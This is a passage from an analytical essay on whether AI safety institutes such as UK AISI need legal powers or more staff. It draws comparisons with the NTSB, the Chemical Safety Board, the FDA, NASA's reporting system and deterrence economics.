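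| Examine it | Refuse access, or offer a limited version | No statutory powers for model access; no independent verification of safety claims |
| Require a change | Decline the advice | Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release |
| Stop the activity | Release the model anyway | No powers to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
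| Punish | Accept some bad publicity | Inadequate liability and redress |
| All of them | Dispute that the risk is too high | No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk |

The missing definitions may be the hardest gap to fill. An official with the power to halt a model must still be able to say how much risk is too much, and a company's lawyers will challenge any limit that Parliament has not already set. The committee wanted the government, not developers, to make such decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them.

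None of the ten gaps is a shortage of staff, although the committee did say that the institute's access to talent needed protecting and strengthening, and that the government could not manage AI safety without the right skills. None is specifically about fines either. The nearest is liability, which lets injured people sue and is closer to the private enforcement that La Porta and his co-authors favoured for securities markets than to fines.

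The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on every gap but doubted that any single approach would be enough. It thought Britain might need five together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

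Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier by considering different harms, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee noted that UK AISI had no statutory power and that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It asked for an AI Bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and a single new independent regulator that could set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions.

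That committee also heard the best British evidence for the opposing view. At least 13 existing regulators have remits that touch on AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that in February some of them told the committee that powers alone would not be enough and that resources were the main obstacle. Their evidence deserves some discount, because regulators have an interest in asking for more money. It is also consistent with asking about powers first, because these regulators already have powers over the firms they oversee and are now short of staff to use them, while UK AISI does not yet have such powers.

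The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most uncompromising version of the argument in 2024, when UK AISI was six months old. It compared the voluntary system with one in which drug companies set standards for testing their own drugs and regulators could not refuse approval. It concluded that testing means little unless a public body can keep a product off the market, and it asked for powers to compel access to models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. The institute was still pressing the idea a year later, when MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) listed regulators' powers of intervention among five tests the institute proposed for an AI bill.

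The Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion about testing is too strong. A test result can help a company fix its product, or help a hospital decide whether to buy it, even if nobody has the power to ban it. The Institute also found that existing tests were easy to game and revealed little about how a product would behave in everyday use. Legal powers would not solve this problem, because an official who could block releases would still be relying on the same poor tests. The Institute also expected powers to be expensive to use. It put the running costs of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to pay.

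### Whether Britain could use such powers

The government has so far declined to give UK AISI the powers the committees wanted. On 6 December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British law would do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without access to the technology. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for independent testing to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. In the same speech, Metreweli made the case for more resources, contrasting the £80 million a year that Britain spends on UK AISI with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, over 25,000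 times as much.

Reynolds has identified a weakness in lists of formal powers. A British order to a company in California is only as strong as the company's wish to do business in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a market of nearly 70 million people made that wish strong enough, and proposed making access to models a condition of operating there. A critic of regulation would reply that companies can launch later in Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on advanced AI models, so such a law cannot explain the British delays, and the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points. The figures show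 a disadvantage, though a fairly small one, and they do not measure how important the delayed models were.

The government has meanwhile moved a little way towards compulsion through a bill on cyber security. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an amendment on 19 October 2026 that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. On Smith's much broader reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could inspect it, order tests and impose sanctions. Both readings may be fair, because a clause that leaves the detail to later regulations can turn out broad or narrow. Listing the clause as a British power over AI companies would mean counting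 a permission to write rules that ministers have not yet written.

### Why a power can matter when nobody uses it

A regulator that has the power to close firms but never uses it may have records that look the same as those of an institute without that power. Two theories explain why firms might treat the two very differently.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the agency's control over what may go on sale "gatekeeping power." A drug company spends years on a product that it cannot sell without approval, so it plans its research around what the reviewers will want to see. It drops drugs that it expects to fail, runs larger trials than it would otherwise choose, and avoids annoying officials whom it will meet again with its next drug. Most of this happens before the FDA has decided anything, so a count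 of refusals would miss most of the power's effect.

The thalidomide case shows an agency using this power with very few staff. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, one of eleven physicians who reviewed drugs for it, four of them part-time. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey judged the safety evidence incomplete and kept asking for more for over a year, and each request restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, so the FDA never had to refuse it. In Britain, where a company needed no official approval to sell a drug, thalidomide had been on sale since 1958 and harmed hundreds of children.

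The same case also shows the limits of a power over sales. While Kelsey was asking for evidence, the company gave thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug. The law barely controlled experimental drugs, and some of the doctors' patients had children with birth defects. Congress tightened the rules later that year. The Commons business committee's concern about AI models that companies use internally before release is similar, because a power over sales would not cover those models.

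Carpenter thinks the FDA's power comes from both its statute and its reputation among doctors, scientists and politicians. Expert staff earned much of that reputation, and without it these groups would have pushed Congress to weaken the law. A new AI regulator with the same statutory wording but no record of good judgment would probably have less influence over companies' research.

The other theory concerns sanctions rather than approvals. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that a regulator should have a range of responses, which they drew as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, the suspension of a license and, at the top, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm keeps resisting and moves back down when the firm cooperates.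 A later article, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, describes this as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement to emerge in recent years.

The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are meant to make persuasion at the bottom work. A firm that knows continued resistance would lead to those sanctions has good reason to settle while the regulator is still trying to persuade it. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called an agency that works this way a "Benign Big Gun" and argued that regulators can speak more softly when they have strong sanctions available.

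He added that regulators also need smaller sanctions, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that fixing a fault would cost a firm £2 million, and that the regulator's only sanction is to revoke a license worth £500 million. The firm puts the chance of losing its license over such a small fault at one in a thousand, so its expected loss from refusing is £0.5 million, and it refuses. If the regulator could also impose a £10 million fine, and the firm put the chance of a fine at 50%, the expected loss would be about £5 million and the firm would fix the fault. The US government had something like the large sanction and no smaller one in June 2026, when it used an export-control directive to force two Anthropic models off the market. UK AISI has no sanctions and can only try to persuade companies.

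Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had already found regulators that fitted the description in *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), a study of 96 Australian agencies that regulated business. Several had enormous powers they almost never used. For example, the Reserve Bank could take over a bank, and the broadcasting regulator could take a station off the air. These agencies relied on discussion and informal pressure, and firms generally listened.

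This evidence is suggestive but weak. Like a fall in fines, an absence of enforcement actions can mean either that firms are obeying the rules or that the agency is lax, and a researcher would need to know how much harm the firms were doing to tell the difference. Braithwaite's later paper, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, limits the theory by accepting that a threat of violence at the top of the pyramid can be counterproductive. Suspending a license is much milder than violence, but a sanction can also be a poor threat if it hurts the government that imposes it. For example, companies might doubt that Britain would ban a model that its own cyber defenders used every day.

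### Laws that waited for a first prosecution

Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk directly tested the value of unused powers in *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002). Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public does not have. It makes other investors wary, since they may be trading against someone who knows more than they do. Bhattacharya and Daouk asked regulators and stock exchanges around the world when their country had banned insider trading and when, if ever, it had first prosecuted someone for it.

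| | Countries with a ban | Countries with at least one prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 34 | 9 |
| By the end of the 1990s | 87 | 38 |

Of the 103 countries with stock markets, 16 had no ban. Another 49, more than half of those with a ban, had never enforced it.

Bhattacharya and Daouk then looked at the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares. If investors feel safer, they accept a lower return, and companies can raise money more cheaply. After allowing for other influences, they found that the cost of equity did not change significantly when a country passed its ban, but fell significantly after the first prosecution. The usual summary is a fall of about 5%, although the size depended on how they measured the cost.

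Investors apparently gave 49 countries no credit for insider trading laws they didn't enforce, even though those laws looked much like the laws of countries that enforced theirs. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges regulators by reading statutes. In *When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), Bhattacharya and Daouk also found that in some countries the cost of equity rose after a ban that nobody enforced. One explanation is that honest insiders obeyed the law and stopped trading, which left the dishonest ones with less competition.

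The timing does not prove that prosecutions caused the fall. Of the 38 first prosecutions, 29 came after 1989, when many countries were also opening their stock markets to foreign investors, which can lower the cost of equity by itself. A government that brings its first prosecution may also be strengthening enforcement in other ways, such as hiring more investigators that year. The study did not count staff.

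Supporters of legal powers can fairly reply that all 38 countries that prosecuted someone had first made insider trading illegal. A regulator in one of the 16 countries without a ban could not have prosecuted anyone for it, however many investigators it hired. The study therefore suggests that a legal power is necessary, though supporters must concede that it is not sufficient. It also suggests that an outsider should ask whether a body has ever used its powers before asking how many people it employs. The study gives little support to headcount, because a small team of lawyers can bring a single prosecution, and investors seem to have responded to the first one. Jackson and Roe's results on staffing are compatible with this, because every regulator they compared already had some powers.

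The reply is more convincing for some powers than for others. An insider-trading ban works only if traders believe they will be caught, and they have little reason to believe that until someone has been. Drug approval works without that belief, because a company must apply for approval before it can lawfully sell a drug. If Parliament required a license for advanced AI models, the regulator would be using its power from the first application. If Parliament created only a power to fine, companies might reasonably wait to see whether the regulator ever fined anyone.

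## The case for judging bodies without powers on their own terms

Ranking AI institutes by their legal powers puts the British and American institutes joint last, although one has a far larger budget than the other. Defenders of the institutes think this judges them on a job they were not given. The institutes test models, develop better tests and advise governments, none of which requires the power to issue orders or fines. Some defenders see the lack of powers as an advantage. A company that shows a regulator a fault in its product may be fined as a result, but it risks much less by showing the fault to scientists who can only advise.

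A body without powers can clearly do useful work. The claim that it works better without them is more doubtful, but American safety agencies offer a way to test it, because some have spent decades investigating industries they cannot regulate.

### Why some people want institutes to stay out of enforcement

In 2024, when the British government was planning an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that the bill should make UK AISI legally independent but not a regulator. It compared UK AISI with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are not regulators and which industry respects for their expertise. It argued that if UK AISI also enforced rules, it would lose that trusted position and its good working relationship with companies.

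The Tony Blair Institute still wanted somebody to enforce the rules, because firms often ignore voluntary codes that nobody monitors or enforces. It proposed that UK AISI check whether companies complied and publish its findings, while others imposed the penalties. Existing regulators would impose them where they could, ministers might do so temporarily using UK AISI's evidence, and a new regulator might eventually take over. This is closer than it seems to the position of the parliamentary committees that later called for new powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for instance, also wanted a separate regulator.

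The Tony Blair Institute supported its claim about trust mainly by analogy. Contributors to its paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who would presumably rather deal with an adviser than a regulator, although the paper notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. The government had set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills, against £400 million for UK AISI over the rest of the decade. The Institute's plan for UK AISI to advise and regulators to enforce would achieve little with that 40-fold gap, so the Institute asked for much more funding for the regulators.

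Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, offered more practical reasons for not giving the institutes powers. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they grouped the first British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Bodies that allocate budgets or regulate firms need procedures to keep their decisions fair and open, and these procedures slow them down. Without such duties, the institutes could stay small and quick and avoid some of the political fights over a valuable industry. Their technical focus may also have helped them hire well-known researchers.

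However, Araujo and colleagues also thought companies had probably given the institutes access partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused. If so, some of the institutes' success came from powers that governments did not yet have but might create. The threat becomes less convincing whenever a minister rules out legislation, as Britain's Business Secretary did for compulsory testing in December 2026.

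Relying on goodwill may also make the institutes less impartial. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes the fear that close ties with companies will have this effect, and such ties are hard to avoid when the institutes need good relations to get access to models. A body with a legal right to evidence can risk annoying the firm that holds it.

### Two boards that investigate but cannot regulate

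The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea. It had 416 employees in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million that year, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It works out why an accident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate transport or begin enforcement action. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, including federal agencies, states, manufacturers and airlines.

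Recipients accept most of the NTSB's recommendations. The board said in 2019 that, on average, they had acted favourably on more than 80%. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations with an acceptable result and 12 with an unacceptable one, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is a success rate of 90%, but it leaves out recommendations that recipients have resisted for years and the board has not closed. There are too few of these to lower the overall rate much. In September 2025, 1,143 of the 15,682 recommendations the board had ever issued were open, or about 7%. Even if the 80% figure covers only closed recommendations, counting every open one as a failure would reduce it to about 74% (0.80 × (15,682 − 1,143) / 15,682).

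Many changes happen before the NTSB recommends anything. In 2025 it recorded 356 "safety actions", changes that companies and agencies make in response to an investigation. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit agency cut the speed limit on the approach to stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour. This is good evidence that a body can change what firms do without being able to order it.

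The board's record is worse with the agencies that write the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accounted for half of the 12 unacceptable results in 2025, against nine acceptable ones. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA remained open after responses the board considered unacceptable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that recipients could take years to act on recommendations and never adopted some important ones, even as more people died in crashes.

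In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB included in the probable cause the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, one of which concerned equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The board had therefore identified a remedy before the crash but could not require anyone to adopt it. Eighteen months later, its chair was still pressing Congress to enact all 50 recommendations from the investigation (de Vries, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*).

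The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does similar work on chemical accidents. Congress modelled it on the NTSB (U.S. Senate, *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*), but it is about a tenth of the size. It has roughly 40 employees, according to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, and Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal year 2026 (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). It has issued more than 1,000 recommendations (Safety+Health, *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2025). By its own counts, it has closed over four-fifths of them, mostly after an acceptable response. A board's size therefore seems to affect how many accidents it can investigate more than how often people take its advice.

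The Chemical Safety Board's political position is weak. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked Congress to abolish it, and the board's *Budget Request FY 2027* records another proposal to end its funding. Congress has so far refused. A body that only gives advice may be easier to abolish than one that issues licenses, because companies can carry on as usual without it.

### What the boards' statutes let them do

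Each of the two boards can inspect and compel information, which are two of the five legal powers, so people are wrong when they describe the boards, as they often do, as having no powers.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence and order transport companies to answer written questions. If someone disobeys, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The Code also lets the board's staff enter an accident site, inspect records and test wreckage. Since May 2024 they have also been able to require manufacturers to hand over design data so that the board can run its own simulations of an accident. After a model caused harm, an AI institute with an equivalent right could demand details of how the company had built and trained it.

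The Chemical Safety Board has much the same powers. Its *Legislative Authority* allows it to issue subpoenas, enter the site of a serious accident and take samples. It can also require companies to report chemical releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforces that requirement.

The CSB has needed these powers. After a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, the board asked for documents about a tank of dangerous acid that had not leaked. The company argued that the board could ask only about what caused the explosion, and a judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. An appeals court upheld the board's right to information about possible future releases, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB’s Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*. A body that relied on voluntary access could not have gone to court when the company refused.

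Each board also works alongside regulators that can turn its findings into rules. The law lets those regulators reject a board's recommendations but requires them to reply. The Transportation Secretary has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must give reasons for any refusal, and the U.S. Code requires the board to publish them. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The head of the EPA and the Labor Secretary have 180 days to answer the CSB.

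A regulator that has to reply to advice may still be unsympathetic to it. In May 2026, the Chemical Safety Board (2026) sent the EPA comments on a proposal to change the agency's rules on preventing chemical accidents. The board asked the EPA to keep, among other things, a provision that lets workers stop work when they feel unsafe. The board's influence depended on whether the EPA wanted its advice.

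The statutes also cast doubt on the idea that firms are frank with the boards because regulators will not learn what they say. The EPA and the Labor Department can see the records that the CSB collects, and the FAA can take part in the NTSB's aviation investigations, though not in deciding the cause. The law protects firms more narrowly, by barring the use of the CSB's findings as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule covers the NTSB's accident reports. These limits on how others can use the findings may make companies more open, but the boards can still compel evidence.

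The boards seem to gain the freedom to criticise regulators by not being regulators themselves. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, and no federal official can make the CSB submit its reports for approval before release. If the FAA had investigated the Washington collision alone, it would have had to decide whether to blame itself. This supports the Tony Blair Institute's argument for independence better than its argument about trust.

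### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a much better example of candour. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975 so that airlines could learn from one another's near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no authority over them, began running the scheme for the FAA.

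NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and air traffic controllers, remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA's rules prevent it from using the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Even if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was not deliberate and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

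The system has no legal powers, and a small team of contractors runs it for a few million dollars a year. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in total. An inspectorate could hardly find so many near misses itself, because the only evidence is often the memory of the people involved.

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA can punish them. Suppose a pilot drifts away from the assigned altitude and would face a 60-day suspension if the FAA proved it. Suppose also that the FAA has a 5% chance of proving it if the pilot says nothing, and a 50% chance if the pilot confesses to the FAA without any promise of leniency. The expected suspension is 3 days for staying silent and 30 days for confessing to the FAA, but zero for reporting to NASA if the pilot meets the conditions, so even a selfish pilot would report to NASA. If the FAA could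 not suspend anyone, the expected suspension would be zero in all three cases, and the pilot's only reason to report would be public spirit.

An AI institute could promise confidentiality, but it could not offer to waive penalties, because there would be none to waive. It would also deal with companies, whereas most of NASA's reports come from individuals. A company deciding whether to reveal a fault in its model has to consider lawsuits, customers and rivals as well as regulators. A scheme like NASA's might therefore work better for engineers inside AI companies than for the companies themselves.

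The system has other limits. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports does not show how common a hazard is. NASA also can't inspect an aircraft to check a pilot's account, and it has to rely on the FAA and the industry to fix any problems the reports reveal.

### Whether the AI institutes have the same advantages

The table compares the three American safety bodies with the three AI bodies on whether each can compel evidence and whether a regulator can act on its findings.

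| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can compel evidence | Who can act on its findings | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 416 | $145m | Yes | FAA and other transport agencies | Within 90 days |
| CSB | About 40 | $14m | Yes | EPA and Labor Department | Within 180 days |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Small contractor team | A few million dollars | No | FAA | No |
| UK AISI | 100+ technical staff | £66m | No | No regulator of advanced models | No |
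| CAISSI | "Tiny" | $10m | No | Commerce Department, through export controls | No |
| EU AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit | €46.5m for set-up | Yes | The Office itself | Not applicable |

UK AISI can't compel evidence, and no British regulator can block a dangerous model before release. It also lacks the independence that the Tony Blair Institute recommended, because it is still part of a government department. Its November 2026 letter went to the prime minister, who could act on it but had no legal duty to reply by a certain date or give reasons for doing nothing.

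CAISSI is closer to a body with real power, because its parent department can use export controls against AI models, as it did in June 2026. But CAISSI has no statutory right to a reply when it finds a danger. It also no longer publishes its research, whereas anyone can look up the NTSB's recommendations and the Transportation Department's answers online.

The CSB's 40 or so employees can demand documents that neither CAISSI nor UK AISI could obtain from an unwilling company. Funding does not explain this difference, since CAISSI's budget is about 70% of the CSB's and UK AISI's is roughly six times the CSB's.

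The EU AI Office has both advantages in one organisation, but it lacks the American system's separation between evaluators and regulators. A company that talks to the Office's evaluators is talking to its regulator, and if the Office overlooked a danger, it would be poorly placed to investigate its own mistake.

An AI institute with the NTSB's statute might still find it harder than the NTSB does to get its advice adopted. The NTSB usually makes recommendations after an accident, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants to know what went wrong. UK AISI mostly tests for harms that have not yet happened, and companies can dispute a predicted harm more easily than one that has occurred.

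The two boards can do without powers to license, halt and penalize because other agencies have them, and the boards do not have to rely on voluntary access. Their success therefore does not show that a body can do without legal powers. The reporting system is the only one of the three that relies on volunteers, and it too depends on a regulator. The AI institutes in London and Washington lack the same powers as the boards, but they also lack most of what makes the boards effective.

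### Comparing staff who do the same job

Defenders of the institutes are still right that it is unfair to compare whole organisations that do different jobs. The NTSB's 416 employees include judges who hear appeals against FAA penalties and staff who help the families of accident victims. Setting that total against UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff would partly compare judges with model testers. It is more useful to compare staff who do the same work, such as testing or investigation.

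A critic could reply that judging bodies on their own terms hides the jobs that nobody is doing, since an institute could always look good if its defenders compared it only on the functions it performs. For example, UK AISI is well ahead of the EU AI Office on testing staff, but a reader who saw only that comparison would not learn that Britain has no counterpart to the NTSB for advanced AI.

The solution is to list the functions oversight needs before looking at who performs them, and to leave the gaps visible. The table below does this for three functions, using Stein and colleagues' count of FAA audit staff for comparison.

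| Function | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | Older bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and inspecting products | 100+ technical staff | "Tiny" | 36 evaluators | FAA: 1,822 |
| Investigating incidents with power to compel evidence | None | None | Has the power; no separate staff count | NTSB: 416 in total; CSB: about 40 |
| Ordering changes or imposing penalties | None | None | Has the power; no separate staff count | FAA and EPA |

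The figures in the first row can be compared, at least roughly. Adding them to the figures in the other rows would make little sense, because a tester cannot do the work of an investigator who has the right to see a company's records. If UK AISI doubled its technical staff, the first figure in its column would double, but the other two entries would still be "None".

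## Can more inspectors make up for weak penalties, or strong penalties for few inspectors?

A government may be able to hire more inspectors or pass a tougher law but not both, so it needs to know how far one can make up for the other. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each makes the other more productive. People who judge regulators by headcount tend to assume that enough good inspectors can compensate for a weak statute. Those who put legal powers first tend to think that extra inspectors achieve little until the law gives firms a reason to listen to them. Under the standard economic model of deterrence, each side appears to be right about some cases.

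### The chance of a fine and the size of the fine

The economist Gary Becker published the model in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). He argues that people break a law if they expect to benefit more from doing so than from doing something else. Let p be the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence and f the punishment, expressed in money. The offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the value the offender places on a given amount of money. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf. Under this model, a firm will comply with a regulation if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is greater than the firm's gain from breaking the rule.

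Staff mainly affect the chance of a penalty, while the law sets its maximum size. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €100 million by skipping a safety test. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as it is for large developers under the EU AI Act, the firm could be fined €600 million. A one-in-six chance of that fine has an expected cost of €100 million, so any higher chance deters the firm. If the maximum fine is only €15 million, the firm comes out €85 million ahead even if it is certain to be fined.

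The table shows how many inspectors a regulator would need to deter this firm. It assumes that each inspector independently has a 5% chance of finding the skipped test, and that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine if anyone finds it.

| Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| €600m | 17% | 4 |
| €300m | 33% | 8 |
| €150m | 67% | 22 |
| €110m | 91% | 47 |
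| €15m | Over 100% | No number is enough |

More inspectors can make up for lower fines over part of this range. If the maximum fine drops from €600 million to €300 million, four more inspectors make up for it. A drop from €150 million to €110 million takes another 25, because new inspectors increasingly find things their colleagues would have found anyway. Hiring stops helping once the fine is below the firm's gain. Likewise, even an enormous fine deters nobody if the regulator has no chance of learning of the breach.

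Staff and penalties are also complements in this model. Raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points adds €60 million to the expected penalty when the fine is €600 million, but only €1.5 million when it is €15 million. Each new inspector therefore deters more when penalties are strong, unless firms are already complying.

If there is no fine, the firm has only its reputation to lose. Suppose a scandal over the skipped test would cost it €250 million in lost customers. A 40% chance that somebody publishes the facts would then be enough to deter it. But if customers would hardly notice, and the scandal would cost only €50 million, even certain exposure would not deter it. A body without penalties can therefore deter firms by publishing what it finds, but only if customers care enough.

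### Why regulators do not rely on enormous fines

Becker's model also gives a reason to have very few inspectors. A fine transfers money at little cost to society, whereas inspectors' time is a real cost. If firms care only about the expected penalty, a government could halve the chance of detection and double the fine, which would deter just as many firms and save on salaries. It could repeat this until it had almost no inspectors and very large fines. Becker thought a similar wish to save money might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them.

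Courts may refuse to impose such penalties. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Suppose a legislature raises the maximum fine in the example from €600 million to €6 billion, and the chance that the firm pays it falls from one in six to one in a hundred. The expected penalty drops from €100 million to €60 million, so the bigger fine deters less.

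Attitudes to risk matter too. A one-in-sixty chance of losing €6 billion has the same average cost as a one-in-six chance of losing €600 million. A firm worried about ruin would fear the €6 billion fine more, but a start-up that expects to fail unless it launches first might not. Becker cites early American estimates suggesting that criminals responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence, which in his model means that they liked taking risks. How companies behave is less clear. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, found that earlier work on regulation had estimated the effects of certainty and severity separately but never formally compared them.

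Some firms also cannot pay large fines. If the firm in the example were worth €200 million, the regulator could collect no more than that from a €600 million fine, and would need a one-in-two chance of imposing it to deter the firm, rather than one in six. Deterring small firms may therefore take more inspectors, relative to what is at stake, than deterring large ones.

Even a large company may have too little to lose to be deterred from risking a catastrophe. Suppose skipping a test creates a 1% chance of an accident that does €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is €10 billion. But a company worth €5 billion can lose only €5 billion, so its expected loss is €50 million, and it gains by skipping the test if that saves more than €50 million. A large enough fine for skipping the test could solve this problem, because the regulator could impose it without waiting for an accident.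 But if the company stood to gain several billion euros from launching early, it might accept any fine it could pay. The regulator would then need the power to halt the launch.

Becker's model also leaves out learning and persuasion. It treats a violation as a choice, but many firms break safety rules unknowingly, for example because nobody noticed that a machine was missing a guard. An inspector who points this out can prevent an injury without threatening anyone. The model therefore probably understates what inspectors can do without penalties, but they may still be able to do little about a firm that knows the rule and chooses to break it.

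### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what more inspections achieve when penalties stay the same. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that supported the project, national law let the regulator close a highly polluting plant, turn off its utilities or force it to install equipment. But the regulator had too few qualified inspectors for the number of plants that broke the limits.

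In the experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections and left the rest to the regulator's usual practice. Each of the 481 plants was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year in total. An engineer and a scientist made each visit. Inspections more than doubled, but the plants' compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

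Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did so little because they went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally sent its inspectors mostly to plants it suspected of being very dirty. The extra visits went to random plants and turned up fewer extreme violators. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that half the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

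Doubling the number of inspections had far less than twice the effect, which is a problem for anyone who measures capacity by headcount. But the experiment is not a clean test of hiring, because it also took away the regulator's choice of where to inspect. A regulator that hired more inspectors would normally keep that choice.

The available penalties may also have limited the effect. Closing a factory hurts its workers and customers, and J-PAL reports that Indian regulators used considerable discretion over when to impose costly punishments. The owner of a plant slightly over the limit might reasonably have expected no penalty after an inspection. If so, the regulator lacked the smaller sanctions that Braithwaite thought regulators needed, and hiring more inspectors would not have provided them.

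### Random inspections in American workplaces

Inspections did more in California. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee about a study of the state's workplace safety agency, conducted with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. From 1996 to 2006, the agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions.

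They measured injuries using insurance claims rather than firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace has become safer. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and their cost fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. Levine very roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings.

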